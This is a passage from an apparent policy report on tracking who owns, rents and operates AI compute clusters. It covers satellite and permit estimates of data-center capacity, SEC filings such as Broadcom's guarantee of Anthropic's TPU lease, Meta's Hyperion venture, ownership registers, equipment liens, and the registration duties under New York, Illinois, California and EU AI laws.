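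Besides carrying statistical error, these estimates depend on someone's decision about which company to list as each chip's owner. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally, so its *FAQ* warns against using the figures to judge what a company owns in a financial sense. For example, Colossus 2 belongs jointly to Musk's AI company and outside investors, but Epoch credits all of it to the AI company for simplicity. That simplification would probably suit an official who wants to know who directs the machines, but a court deciding who can seize them couldn't rely on it.

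TPU ownership is harder to estimate. Epoch AI credited every TPU to Google through 2025, which was correct as long as customers could only rent them from Google. But Anthropic had already placed orders worth $21 billion with Broadcom, and in April 2026 Epoch expected Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of that year's TPUs. By September, Broadcom was shipping Google's Ironwood TPUs for Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*.

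The first gigawatt of these chips should come to roughly 600,000 TPUs, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. A dataset that still credited all TPUs to Google would assign them to the wrong company. They would be listed under Anthropic if assigned by purchase order, or under AI XPV, the vehicle that leases racks to Anthropic, if assigned by legal title. This choice reassigns more computing power than Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025, and about as much as the full width of the 90 percent interval for Google's TPU fleet (3.1 million to 4.5 million).

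If Epoch treated AI XPV as it treats joint ventures, it would credit the chips to Anthropic. That seems right for tracking who has computing power, as long as the entry explains this treatment. Amazon's proposed sale and leaseback of $8 billion of chips presumably wouldn't change Epoch's count, and it shouldn't, because Amazon would still run the chips.

Rentals cause similar problems in the user estimates. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at its two Colossus sites. Epoch AI subtracted about 280,000 for Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents, and attributed the remaining 1.1 million or so to SpaceX's own AI team. But Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2. If the roughly 100,000 GPUs it has there are Blackwells, they equal about 250,000 more H100-equivalents, and SpaceX's team would have had closer to 870,000. Google's rental and a smaller one by the developer Reflection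 AI reduce the figure further.

### What satellites and permits can measure

A large AI data center is easy to recognize from above by its electrical substation and its rows of cooling equipment and backup generators. When Epoch knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the buildings they found with an Amazon site in Indiana.

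Analysts can also estimate a data center's size from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data-center database explains how analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. They multiply the number of units by the heat each can remove, then subtract an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the site implies almost exactly the same capacity.

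Permits can show what a company plans to build. Backup generators burn diesel, so operators usually need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators. These figures can mislead, because the largest AI sites increasingly have backup power for only part of their load. Combining several sources works best. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six sources, which put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

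Images can sometimes show whether equipment is running. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch's data, includes a note that in December 2025 some of the cooling units at Alibaba's Zhangbei site in northern China had snow in their fan openings and others didn't. A working unit blows out warm air that melts the snow, so the snowy ones were probably switched off.

Epoch's analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual figure, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts will usually have between 71 and 140. Some errors are larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. An Amazon standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

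The bigger limitation is undiscovered sites. In November 2025 the database covered only about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, coverage had reached an estimated 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database then had about 100 sites, and the largest sites were the most likely to be included. A site with 5,000 H100s, the size that worried Scher and Thiergart, would need only about 7 megawatts and could look like an ordinary office data center.

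Repeating this work would take a government some effort. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a comparable model to companies.

### Who is inside the building

The roof of a data center doesn't show who rents the machines inside. Epoch AI's database labels each owner and user it names as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and its labels for users are often weaker than its labels for owners. Epoch is confident that CoreWeave owns the chips at sites in Dalton, Georgia, and in southern Norway, but lists OpenAI as their user only speculatively. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, the *Google Omaha* page lists DeepMind as a speculative user. For some sites, the database lists no user.

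In shared buildings, images may not even show how large one tenant's cluster is. Musk's AI company occupies part of a data center in Atlanta, where the cooling equipment also serves other tenants. Epoch can list 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 A100s for the company there only because Business Insider found the numbers in documents submitted to a local development authority.

Colossus 2 is now the largest data center in the database, at about 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Its cooling fans looked the same in images taken before and after Anthropic began renting there. Everything the public knows about how SpaceX and Anthropic divide the site comes from company statements and filings. Images also can't show whether a data center is training a new model or running an old one, which matters for any rule that depends on a training run.

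### What the estimates are good enough for

Public evidence can show which developers are able to cross a training-compute threshold. The lowest figure in any of the five intervals is 587,000 H100-equivalents, for SpaceXAI. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, these could perform 10^26 operations in about five days. All five developers therefore had ample capacity for such a run, and no plausible error in the estimates changes that. But the estimates can't show whether any of them carried out such a run, or whether a particular run reached 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

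These estimates could not help enforce a cap on a developer's total computing power unless the developer exceeded it by a huge margin. Suppose an international agreement allowed each developer 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The intervals for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's lab all include that limit, and only SpaceXAI would clearly have complied at the end of 2025.

Inspectors could use public evidence to choose sites to visit. For most of the very large sites, they could get an address, a rough size and usually the name of the chips' owner. They could also question a company that claimed 50 megawatts at a site with cooling for 300. The same evidence would not reliably reveal a cluster that somebody wanted to hide. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be half a percent of what suppliers had sold by the end of 2025, far too little to show up in the totals. A single buyer's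 diverted chips would also be too few to show up.

In an emergency, an official might be able to use the database to find the building and the company that runs the machines. At Dalton, the official could then call CoreWeave and ask it to cut the power. But the database's entry for OpenAI there is speculative, so an investigator would need CoreWeave's customer records to confirm whose model had been running.

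## Reading financial filings and company registers

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the American public must disclose their large debts, leases and guarantees in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Anyone can read these reports for free. Executives can face lawsuits or prosecution over false statements in them, so the reports are better evidence than a leaked memo or a count of a data center's cooling fans. But the disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so an official will often find the size of a debt without the name of the other company involved.

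### What companies must tell investors

Quarterly and annual reports (Forms 10-Q and 10-K) contain a company's accounts and the notes that explain them. Form 8-K covers single events, and a company normally has four business days to file one. These are the items most likely to involve a cluster:

| Disclosure | What triggers it | Must the company name the other party? |
|---|---|---|
| Major agreement (Form 8-K, Item 1.01) | The company signs a material contract outside its ordinary business | Yes |
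| New debt or lease (Form 8-K, Item 2.03) | The company takes on a material loan or lease | Not expressly |
| New off-balance-sheet arrangement (Form 8-K, Item 2.03) | The company becomes liable, even conditionally, through a material guarantee or similar tie to an entity outside its accounts | Not expressly, but it must give the most it could have to pay |
| Note on unconsolidated entities | The company has an interest in a variable interest entity (VIE) that it leaves out of its own accounts | No, and it may group similar entities together |
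| Note on leases not yet begun | The company has signed leases that create significant rights and obligations | No |
| Note on guarantees | The company has guaranteed somebody else's obligations, even if it is unlikely to have to pay | No, unless the other party is related to it |
| Note on major customers | One customer provides at least 10 percent of revenue | No |

None of these items requires a company to disclose a data center's address or the number of chips in it. Annual reports also cover a company's principal properties, but a general description is enough. Item 1.01 is the only item that clearly requires names, and it has a large gap. Renting out computing capacity is ordinary business for a cloud company, so the company has to report such a contract only if its business substantially depends on it.

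Most of these rules apply only to material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Suppose Microsoft and a neocloud with annual revenue of $2 billion each lease 20,000 chips for $1 billion. The lease is material for the neocloud, but Microsoft might include it in a total and never mention it separately. Yet either cluster, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, could perform 10^26 operations in about five months. The largest companies can therefore acquire enough computing power to cross a training-compute threshold without disclosing it separately to investors. Private companies usually file nothing, and most of the vehicles that hold chips are private.

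Until 2020, the SEC required a company to name any customer that provided at least 10 percent of its revenue if losing that customer would seriously hurt the business. The SEC replaced this rule with a general instruction to discuss dependence on important customers, so SpaceX could report a "Customer B" without naming it.

A company's biggest customer may be a middleman. In the quarter that ended on May 3, 2026, Broadcom made 42 percent of its sales, or about $9.3 billion, to one unnamed distributor, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Broadcom believes its five largest end customers together accounted for about 45 percent of sales through all channels. An official could not tell from either figure how many chips any one AI developer had bought.

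### Broadcom's note, phrase by phrase

In the same quarterly report, Broadcom disclosed its guarantee of Anthropic's rent without naming Anthropic. The passage is in Note 11, on "subsequent events", because Broadcom made the arrangement on June 8, five weeks after the quarter ended on May 3. An official who looked only at the balance sheet would therefore miss the guarantee. They wouldn't find it in the preceding note either, where Broadcom mentions that it sometimes indemnifies customers, lessors and lessees, but gives no names or totals because it considers the liability immaterial.

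Other documents supply most of what Note 11 leaves out:

| Broadcom's wording | What it refers to | Where to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "an investor partner" | Investors led by Apollo, with Blackstone | Joint press release, June 9 |
| "a customer" | Anthropic | Joint press release, June 9 |
| "custom AI accelerators designed by us" | Google's TPUs | Broadcom's Form 8-K, April 6 |
| "access to compute capacity" | More than 1 gigawatt at Fluidstack-based sites | Joint press release, June 9 |
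| "maximum exposure of $29 billion" | The limit of Broadcom's guarantee, which supports $30 billion of debt | Epoch AI's account of the loans |

Readers could mistake one deal for two because both $29 billion and $35 billion are cited. The whole financing is $35 billion, and $29 billion is the most Broadcom could have to pay.

The note and the press release from Broadcom and its partners match by date and subject, and a third document makes it almost certain that they describe the same deal. Sullivan & Cromwell, the law firm that advised Broadcom, published *S&C Advises Broadcom on $35 Billion Capital Solution with Apollo and Blackstone* (2026) on June 9, and the full title ends with "to Accelerate AI Compute for Anthropic". Law firms like to advertise large deals, so their websites are worth searching when a filing leaves out a name.

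The April filing is easier to misread. Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) named both Google and Anthropic and announced that Anthropic would get access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity. Broadcom filed it under Item 8.01, "Other Events", which is for news that companies choose to report. This capacity is probably separate from the machines in the June lease, though an official could confuse the two. It starts in 2027 and depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success", while the racks in the June deal were due from mid-2026. The April filing is good evidence of who Broadcom's customer is and what kind of chip it uses, but not of what the June lease contains.

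Even with all these documents, an official wouldn't have the lessor's registered name, the street addresses or the number of chips. Those should be in the lease and its schedules, which the official would have to request from the parties.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

Critics of AI financing often cite Hyperion, a data-center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved the project, which was already under construction, into a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. Latham & Watkins (2025), which advised Meta, described it as a $27 billion venture.

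The Blue Owl funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025). Each side agreed to pay its share of about $27 billion in development costs, or about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. The money is for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. That list doesn't include chips, so the venture probably owns the campus without the computing cluster inside it.

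Much of the money comes from lenders. Meta said in its announcement that part of the capital Blue Owl was raising would come from debt issued to the bond manager PIMCO and a few other investors. In a January letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), four senators put the total raised at nearly $30 billion, most of it debt. That is more than the development costs, perhaps because it includes interest during construction.

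Meta has agreed to lease the entire campus once construction ends, under initial four-year leases that it can extend. Lenders would not normally lend tens of billions of dollars against a data center in rural Louisiana on the basis of four years of rent, so Meta added a residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends or doesn't renew a lease and certain conditions are met, it will pay the venture an amount that depends on what the campus is then worth, up to a cap.

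This protects the lenders, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the guaranteed value is $15 billion, the cap is $12 billion, and the campus is worth $10 billion when Meta leaves. Meta pays the $5 billion shortfall. If the campus is worth only $1 billion, the shortfall is $14 billion, but Meta pays only the $12 billion cap. The lenders can therefore count on Meta for much longer than the four years of the first leases, while Meta can still leave.

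Meta decided not to consolidate the venture, so the venture's assets and debts stay off Meta's balance sheet. Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026) reported that Meta classed the venture as a variable interest entity (VIE) and concluded that it was not the venture's primary beneficiary.

Meta's guarantee and its 20 percent share could easily be a significant financial stake, so the question under FASB's test is mainly whether Meta has power over the venture. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property. GMT8 Press' *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project* (2026) points out that Meta knows how to run data centers, while Blue Owl is an investment company. That suggests Meta has the power. But a manager who carries out the owners' decisions doesn't necessarily have power over them, and Blue Owl's funds own four-fifths of the venture.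 If the most important decisions are whom to lease the campus to after Meta leaves, or when to sell it, the majority owner may well make them.

Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, singled out the question in its report on Meta's 2025 accounts. Wallstreetcn called this a rare warning and a "key audit matter". The American term is "critical audit matter", which means an important part of the accounts that required especially difficult or subjective judgment by the auditor. The flag suggests that the accounting depended heavily on judgment and that Ernst & Young looked at it carefully, not that it disagreed with Meta. An auditor that thought the accounts were materially wrong would have to qualify its opinion or issue an adverse one.

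### Why the accounting doesn't identify the operator

An official who wants to know who will run AI models at Hyperion can ignore this argument. Meta will lease the whole campus and manage the property, and it will presumably install its own chips and choose which computing jobs to run. If Ernst & Young had persuaded Meta to consolidate, billions of dollars of assets and debt would have appeared on Meta's balance sheet, but the engineers and their work would not have changed.

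An official who checked the venture's ownership records would find Blue Owl, an investment firm that does not train models. Meta's balance sheet would show a minority investment but not the campus that the venture owns. The lease directly identifies Meta as the tenant, and Meta announced the lease in a press release.

The official should still date that answer, because the lease starts only when construction is complete and Meta could leave four years later. Until then, the lease belongs in Meta's note on leases that have not yet begun. The amount in that note may also reflect a shorter stay than Meta expects, because under the accounting rules a tenant counts an optional extension only if it is reasonably certain to use it.

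### The federal ownership register

Company registers could in theory cover the private companies that investor disclosure misses. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. The act required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A beneficial owner was anyone who had "substantial control" of the company or owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. Warrants and options also counted as ownership interests, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Corporate Transparency Wave* (2024) explains, so the register might have listed some investors who hadn't yet bought their shares.

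The register no longer covers American companies. FinCEN first exempted them in an interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). A final rule made the exemption permanent from August 14, 2026, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026) by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners, but only the foreign ones.

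The U.S. Department of the Treasury said in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the requirements were ended because the paperwork burdened millions of law-abiding business owners. Treasury also announced that FinCEN would delete the information it had already collected about Americans.

Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to overturn FinCEN's beneficial ownership reporting rule and stop the agency from deleting old records. They argue that FinCEN has exempted 99.9 percent of businesses from the law. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026), FinCEN plans to finish the deletion by February 2027. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption remains in force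 for now and that FinCEN may already have begun deleting records, so officials with a legal right to the old data should request it now.

The loss probably matters less for compute oversight than for catching money launderers. The original law exempted 23 types of entity, including large operating companies and certain investment firms and subsidiaries, so it would have left out many of the companies that finance AI. A full report for LeaseCo, the vehicle in the invented cluster, might have named an executive at FundCo. It would not have named LabCo, which chooses every job on the cluster, because LabCo owns no part of LeaseCo.

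An ownership register would be most useful for an obscure reseller. If a little-known company rents 5,000 chips, the name of the person who ultimately owns it is a good place to start.

### New York's version

New York passed its own law in 2023, the LLC Transparency Act, for limited liability companies (LLCs), a legal form that many special-purpose vehicles take. As amended in 2024, it would have covered LLCs formed in New York and those formed elsewhere but registered to do business there. However, the legislature had borrowed the law's key definitions from the federal law, so when FinCEN exempted domestic companies, the exemption applied under New York's law too.

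State legislators passed a bill to cut the link, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on December 19, 2025. Morgan Lewis' *Governor's Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026) quotes her view that further requirements on LLCs were "not in the interest of New York State". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but covers only LLCs formed outside the United States and authorized to do business in New York. LLCs authorized before that date have until December 31, 2026, to report their owners or claim an exemption, according to Baker McKenzie's *New York LLC Transparency Act* (2026).

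Very few companies are likely to report. *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026), published by Reinvent Albany, which campaigned for the bill, puts foreign LLCs at 0.04 percent of all LLCs in the country. The law firm Willkie expects few filings because almost all foreign companies with American operations work through subsidiaries formed in the United States, which can avoid the law.

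Reinvent Albany also describes the remaining companies as "foreign-owned", which is misleading, because the test is the LLC's place of formation. The difference matters for anyone looking into an offshore customer:

| Company | Reports owners to FinCEN? | Reports owners to New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware LLC owned by an American fund | No | No |
| Delaware LLC owned by a Chinese company | No | No |
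| Cayman Islands LLC registered in New York | Foreign owners only, unless exempt | Yes, unless exempt |
| Cayman Islands LLC registered only in Texas | Foreign owners only, unless exempt | No |

A Chinese developer could form a company in Delaware and rent chips through it without revealing its owners to either register. Officials would then depend mainly on the cloud provider's own customer checks.

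New York keeps its records confidential, so journalists and researchers can't search them. Government agencies can obtain them for official duties or law enforcement. Whether compute oversight counts as either would depend on the agency's legal powers.

### Notices of liens on equipment

Lien notices are less well known than ownership registers and may be more useful for finding chips. When a lender takes a company's equipment as collateral, it usually files a short public notice so that other lenders know about its claim. The notice is called a UCC-1 financing statement, after the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on which states base their commercial law. It gives the names and addresses of the borrower and lender and indicates the collateral. Lenders file against private companies as well as public ones, because a lender that doesn't file could lose its priority over other creditors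 if the borrower goes bankrupt.

Suppose LeaseCo is a Delaware LLC, its chips are in Texas, and BankCo has financed them. BankCo normally files notice of its lien in Delaware, the borrower's legal home, so an official who searched the Texas records for liens on data-center equipment would probably miss it. The official also needs LeaseCo's exact registered name, because the states index these notices by borrower.

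Lessors often file notices too, in case a court later decides that the lease was really a loan. Such a notice lists the tenant as the borrower would be listed. If LeaseCo filed one against CloudCo, the neocloud that rents the chips, an official who knew only CloudCo's name could use the notice to identify LeaseCo. This is one of the few public records that can connect a private lessor to a private tenant.

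The description of the collateral in a UCC-1 notice varies. One lender may attach a list of servers with serial numbers, while another writes "all assets of the debtor", which is also acceptable. The lender named may be a bank acting as agent for a group of funds. The notice doesn't have to give the size of the loan, and a lender can file before it has lent anything. An official can therefore use a UCC-1 to identify which companies to question, but it doesn't prove that the chips have arrived.

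A notice normally lapses after five years unless the lender renews it. Many of the new AI leases also last about five years, so the notice may lapse around the time the machines change hands.

### Calls for more financial disclosure

In January 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith argued at length against opaque AI debt in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. They wrote to him as chair of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators. They expected companies to spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028, about half of it from sources other than their own cash. They projected that private credit funds would supply $800 billion, four times as much as ordinary bonds would.

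They used Hyperion as their main example and argued that its structure lets Meta appear less indebted than it is and so borrow more. They noted that days after news of the venture, Meta announced plans to raise up to $30 billion in bonds. They asked the council to open a formal investigation and wanted Treasury's Office of Financial Research to use its power to compel data from banks, insurers, private credit funds and others.

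Companies that use these structures have a reasonable defense. The structures are lawful, and accounting standards specify when a company may leave a venture out of its accounts. Meta published the main terms of its lease and guarantee when it announced the deal, and its auditor drew attention to the accounting. The bond investors could study the terms before buying. Meta also had a business reason to pay for flexibility, since nobody knows how much computing power it will need in ten years.

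This defense mostly succeeds for Hyperion, and the senators' claim that the approach "conceals" Meta's financial condition goes too far. The defense is weaker for people further from such deals. The senators point out that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have money in a $7 billion Blue Owl infrastructure fund. Members of those plans share the risk but are unlikely to see a lease.

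In June 2026 Warren and Blumenthal followed up with a bill that would direct the Office of Financial Research to collect data from financial companies on their exposure to AI (Senate Banking Committee, *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Under the bill's text (Senate Banking Committee, *AI Bubble Transparency Act*), the reports would cover the size of each exposure and the AI company's total debts, including those held off its balance sheet. The office's director could also ask for any other information needed to evaluate the exposure. That might include a tenant's name, because lenders depend on the tenant's rent, but it would be hard to justify asking what computing jobs run on a cluster.

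The AI Now Institute goes further and proposes either a ban on hiding data-center investments in special-purpose vehicles (SPVs) or a full investigation of the deals. An investigation would help compute oversight more than a ban, because the investigators would read the leases. A ban could make some sites harder to find. If Meta had built Hyperion with its own money, it would have had no joint venture to announce and no separate lease to disclose.

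## Reading the registrations that AI and data-centre laws require

Companies' filings for investors rarely identify who is training a model, but AI safety laws regulate the developer directly. From January 1, 2027, the largest AI developers must register with New York and Illinois, and developers already have to notify the European Union of their most powerful models. A separate European law covers data centres.

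| Law | What brings someone under it | Who reports | Owners they must name |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Its developer | The developer's large shareholders, if its revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same | Its developer | Same |
| California's SB 53 | Same | Its developer | None |
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Its provider, usually the developer | None |
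| EU data-center reporting | At least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | The data center's owner or operator | The data center's owner |

None of these laws requires anyone to name the owner of the chips.

### New York's disclosure statement

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls a company a "frontier developer" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. It becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only a large frontier developer has to file a disclosure statement. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the statement must contain:

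- every name under which the developer does business
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
- its main owners
- three people whom officials can contact.

Which owners a developer has to list depends on whether the company's shares trade publicly. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer lists everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only those with 50 percent or more. Going public could therefore shorten a developer's list from a dozen investors to none. Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, about 3.6 percent, would be too small for either list.

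Some companies seem to fall under both rules. Suppose a publicly traded parent owns 60 percent of a private developer and an outside investor owns 10 percent. The developer is privately held, so it should list the investor. But because its parent is publicly traded, the developer could argue that it has to list only the parent. The new office that administers the act would have to settle this and decide what an "interest" is. The act doesn't specify, for instance, whether the Anthropic share that carries most of the votes but no economic rights counts as a 50 percent interest.

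Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially. Failing to file, or to correct false information, costs $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. A full year of fines would total $365,000, about what Anthropic pays SpaceX for 13 minutes of computing capacity. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), reads the act as also letting the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first failure to file and $3 million for later ones. Even these larger penalties would be small for a company of Anthropic's size.

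New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state has not announced who has registered. The office must publish a list of the developers that file. The act exempts incident reports from New York's freedom-of-information law but doesn't mention disclosure statements, so journalists may be able to get the statements on request, unless another exemption applies.

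### A data center the statement can miss

Fluidstack rents space for Anthropic at Lake Mariner, in western New York. If Anthropic trains or runs a frontier model there, the act applies to that model, because it covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Anthropic's disclosure statement has to list its offices in New York, but a hall of rented racks in another company's building would hardly count as an office, so the statement would not have to mention Lake Mariner.

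The invented cluster of 20,000 chips shows how much else is missing. Assume that LabCo, the developer, is private and counts as large.

| Company | Part in the cluster | In LabCo's statement? |
|---|---|---|
| LabCo | Chooses every job | Yes, as the company filing |
| ParentCo | Owns 60 percent of LabCo | Yes |
| CloudCo | Runs the machines and can cut the power | No |
| LeaseCo | Holds title to the chips | No |
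| BankCo | Can take over the lease after a default | No |
| ChipCo | Guarantees much of the chips' resale value | No |

An official who needed to stop a job would find a useful telephone number for LabCo in the statement, but would have to ask LabCo for CloudCo's name. If LabCo refused to cooperate, the statement wouldn't help any further.

Changing clusters doesn't require a renewal either, because the statement contains no information about clusters that could go out of date. Anthropic could take over another facility the size of Colossus 1 without having to file anything new with New York.

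New York could fix some of this without passing another law. A developer's statement has to include "all the information required by the office", and the office may consider additional reporting requirements that would make AI safer and more transparent. It could try to require a list of cloud providers and sites on that basis. Developers might object that the legislature specified the statement's contents and never mentioned hardware. But the office could reasonably argue that a regulator dealing with a dangerous model needs to know where it is running.

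### From computing costs to revenue

New York originally used computing costs to decide which developers were large. Loring's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed to replace this test with the $500 million revenue requirement when the governor signed the act in December 2025. The governor signed the amendment making this change in March 2026. The new threshold matches California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

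The change makes it less important who owns the hardware. Under a test based on computing costs, someone has to price the computing power. One developer may rent its chips at the market rate, another may own them, and a third may get a discount from a supplier that is also a shareholder. Their costs for the same training run could differ widely unless the law priced all three at a standard rate. Revenue is easier to check, particularly for a public company with audited accounts, and it doesn't depend on how the developer obtained its chips.

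But revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can train. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $20 million in sales could train a model as powerful as OpenAI's and still not count as large, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or file a disclosure statement. Under the old approach, its spending on computing could have been enough for it to be covered. The test also uses sales from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales pass $500 million in 2027 does not count as large until 2028.

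Counting affiliates' revenue closes part of the gap. If LabCo earns $200 million and ParentCo earns $400 million, LabCo counts as large because ParentCo controls it. CloudCo's revenue doesn't count, however much computing power LabCo rents from it. The act defines affiliates by "control" but doesn't give a percentage. Two giant companies that each owned half of a small lab might therefore both argue that they don't control it, just as they could argue under the accounting test.

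### Counting a rented training run

Renting chips doesn't change who must report under the three state laws. They define a developer as a person who "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, regardless of who possesses the chips. The word "initiated" covers developers that hire a contractor to do the work. If LabCo pays a cloud company to train a model on a managed platform, LabCo has still initiated the training.

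The state laws also cover a training run that a developer splits between providers, because the developer counts all the model's operations across providers. The laws apply even if neither provider notices that the total has crossed the threshold.

Companies could still try to divide the work among themselves. New York's definition of a "person" includes a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that train one model together might count as a single developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same wording. California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), does not include that wording in its definitions.

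The laws are less clear about models built on another company's work. All three states add the computing power used in a developer's later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. Suppose LabCo downloads a free model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and spends another 2 × 10^25 improving it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But New York and California define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and LabCo has used only a fifth of that amount. Lawyers could argue either way about whether LabCo qualifies, and a regulator looking at its cluster would see only the 2 × 10^25 operations.

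### Where the three states differ

Morrison Foerster points out that California has no equivalent of New York's disclosure statement. Large developers in California publish safety frameworks and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. An official can learn from these documents that a company has a powerful unreleased model, but the company doesn't have to disclose in them who owns it or where the model runs.

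Illinois requires nearly the same statement as New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* has the same 5 and 50 percent rules and the same fine of $1,000 a day, but developers must renew the statement every year instead of every two years. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law's main difference from the other two is that large developers need annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

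The auditors will check safety practices, so they have no general duty to trace chips. They may still learn a provider's name, because a developer's framework has to cover how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and those weights often sit on rented machines. The public version of the audit report can leave such details out.

A developer that sells its models nationwide will probably treat the three laws as one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, but they contain no requirements for hardware.

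### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations in total to train a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the act presumes a general-purpose model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models. Such a model counts as having "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission and take extra safety measures, though the provider can argue that the model doesn't deserve the label.

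This makes much smaller clusters relevant. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 5,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in about 58 days and the American states' threshold in about 19 months.

The provider is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, or that has someone else develop it and markets it under its own name. A company that only leases out the chips fits neither description. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the Commission's guidelines give examples of who counts as a provider, beginning with the developer.

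In an annex to those guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains how to count training compute. A provider can work from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the time they ran and the share of their capacity it used. It can also work from the size of the model and its training data, because training usually takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) for every token (a short piece of text) in the data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is enough to require notification in Europe but not to trigger any duty under the state laws. The provider can do this second calculation without knowing who owns the chips, and a regulator that has the parameter and token counts can repeat it.

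Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that training a large model involves "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so a provider can know in advance that it will meet the threshold. The contracts for a cluster could therefore be evidence of when the provider knew. If a developer leased 50,000 chips in March to train one model but didn't notify the Commission until December, the Commission would have good reason to ask why the developer waited.

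The Commission could not penalize late notification at first. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

### What European data centers report

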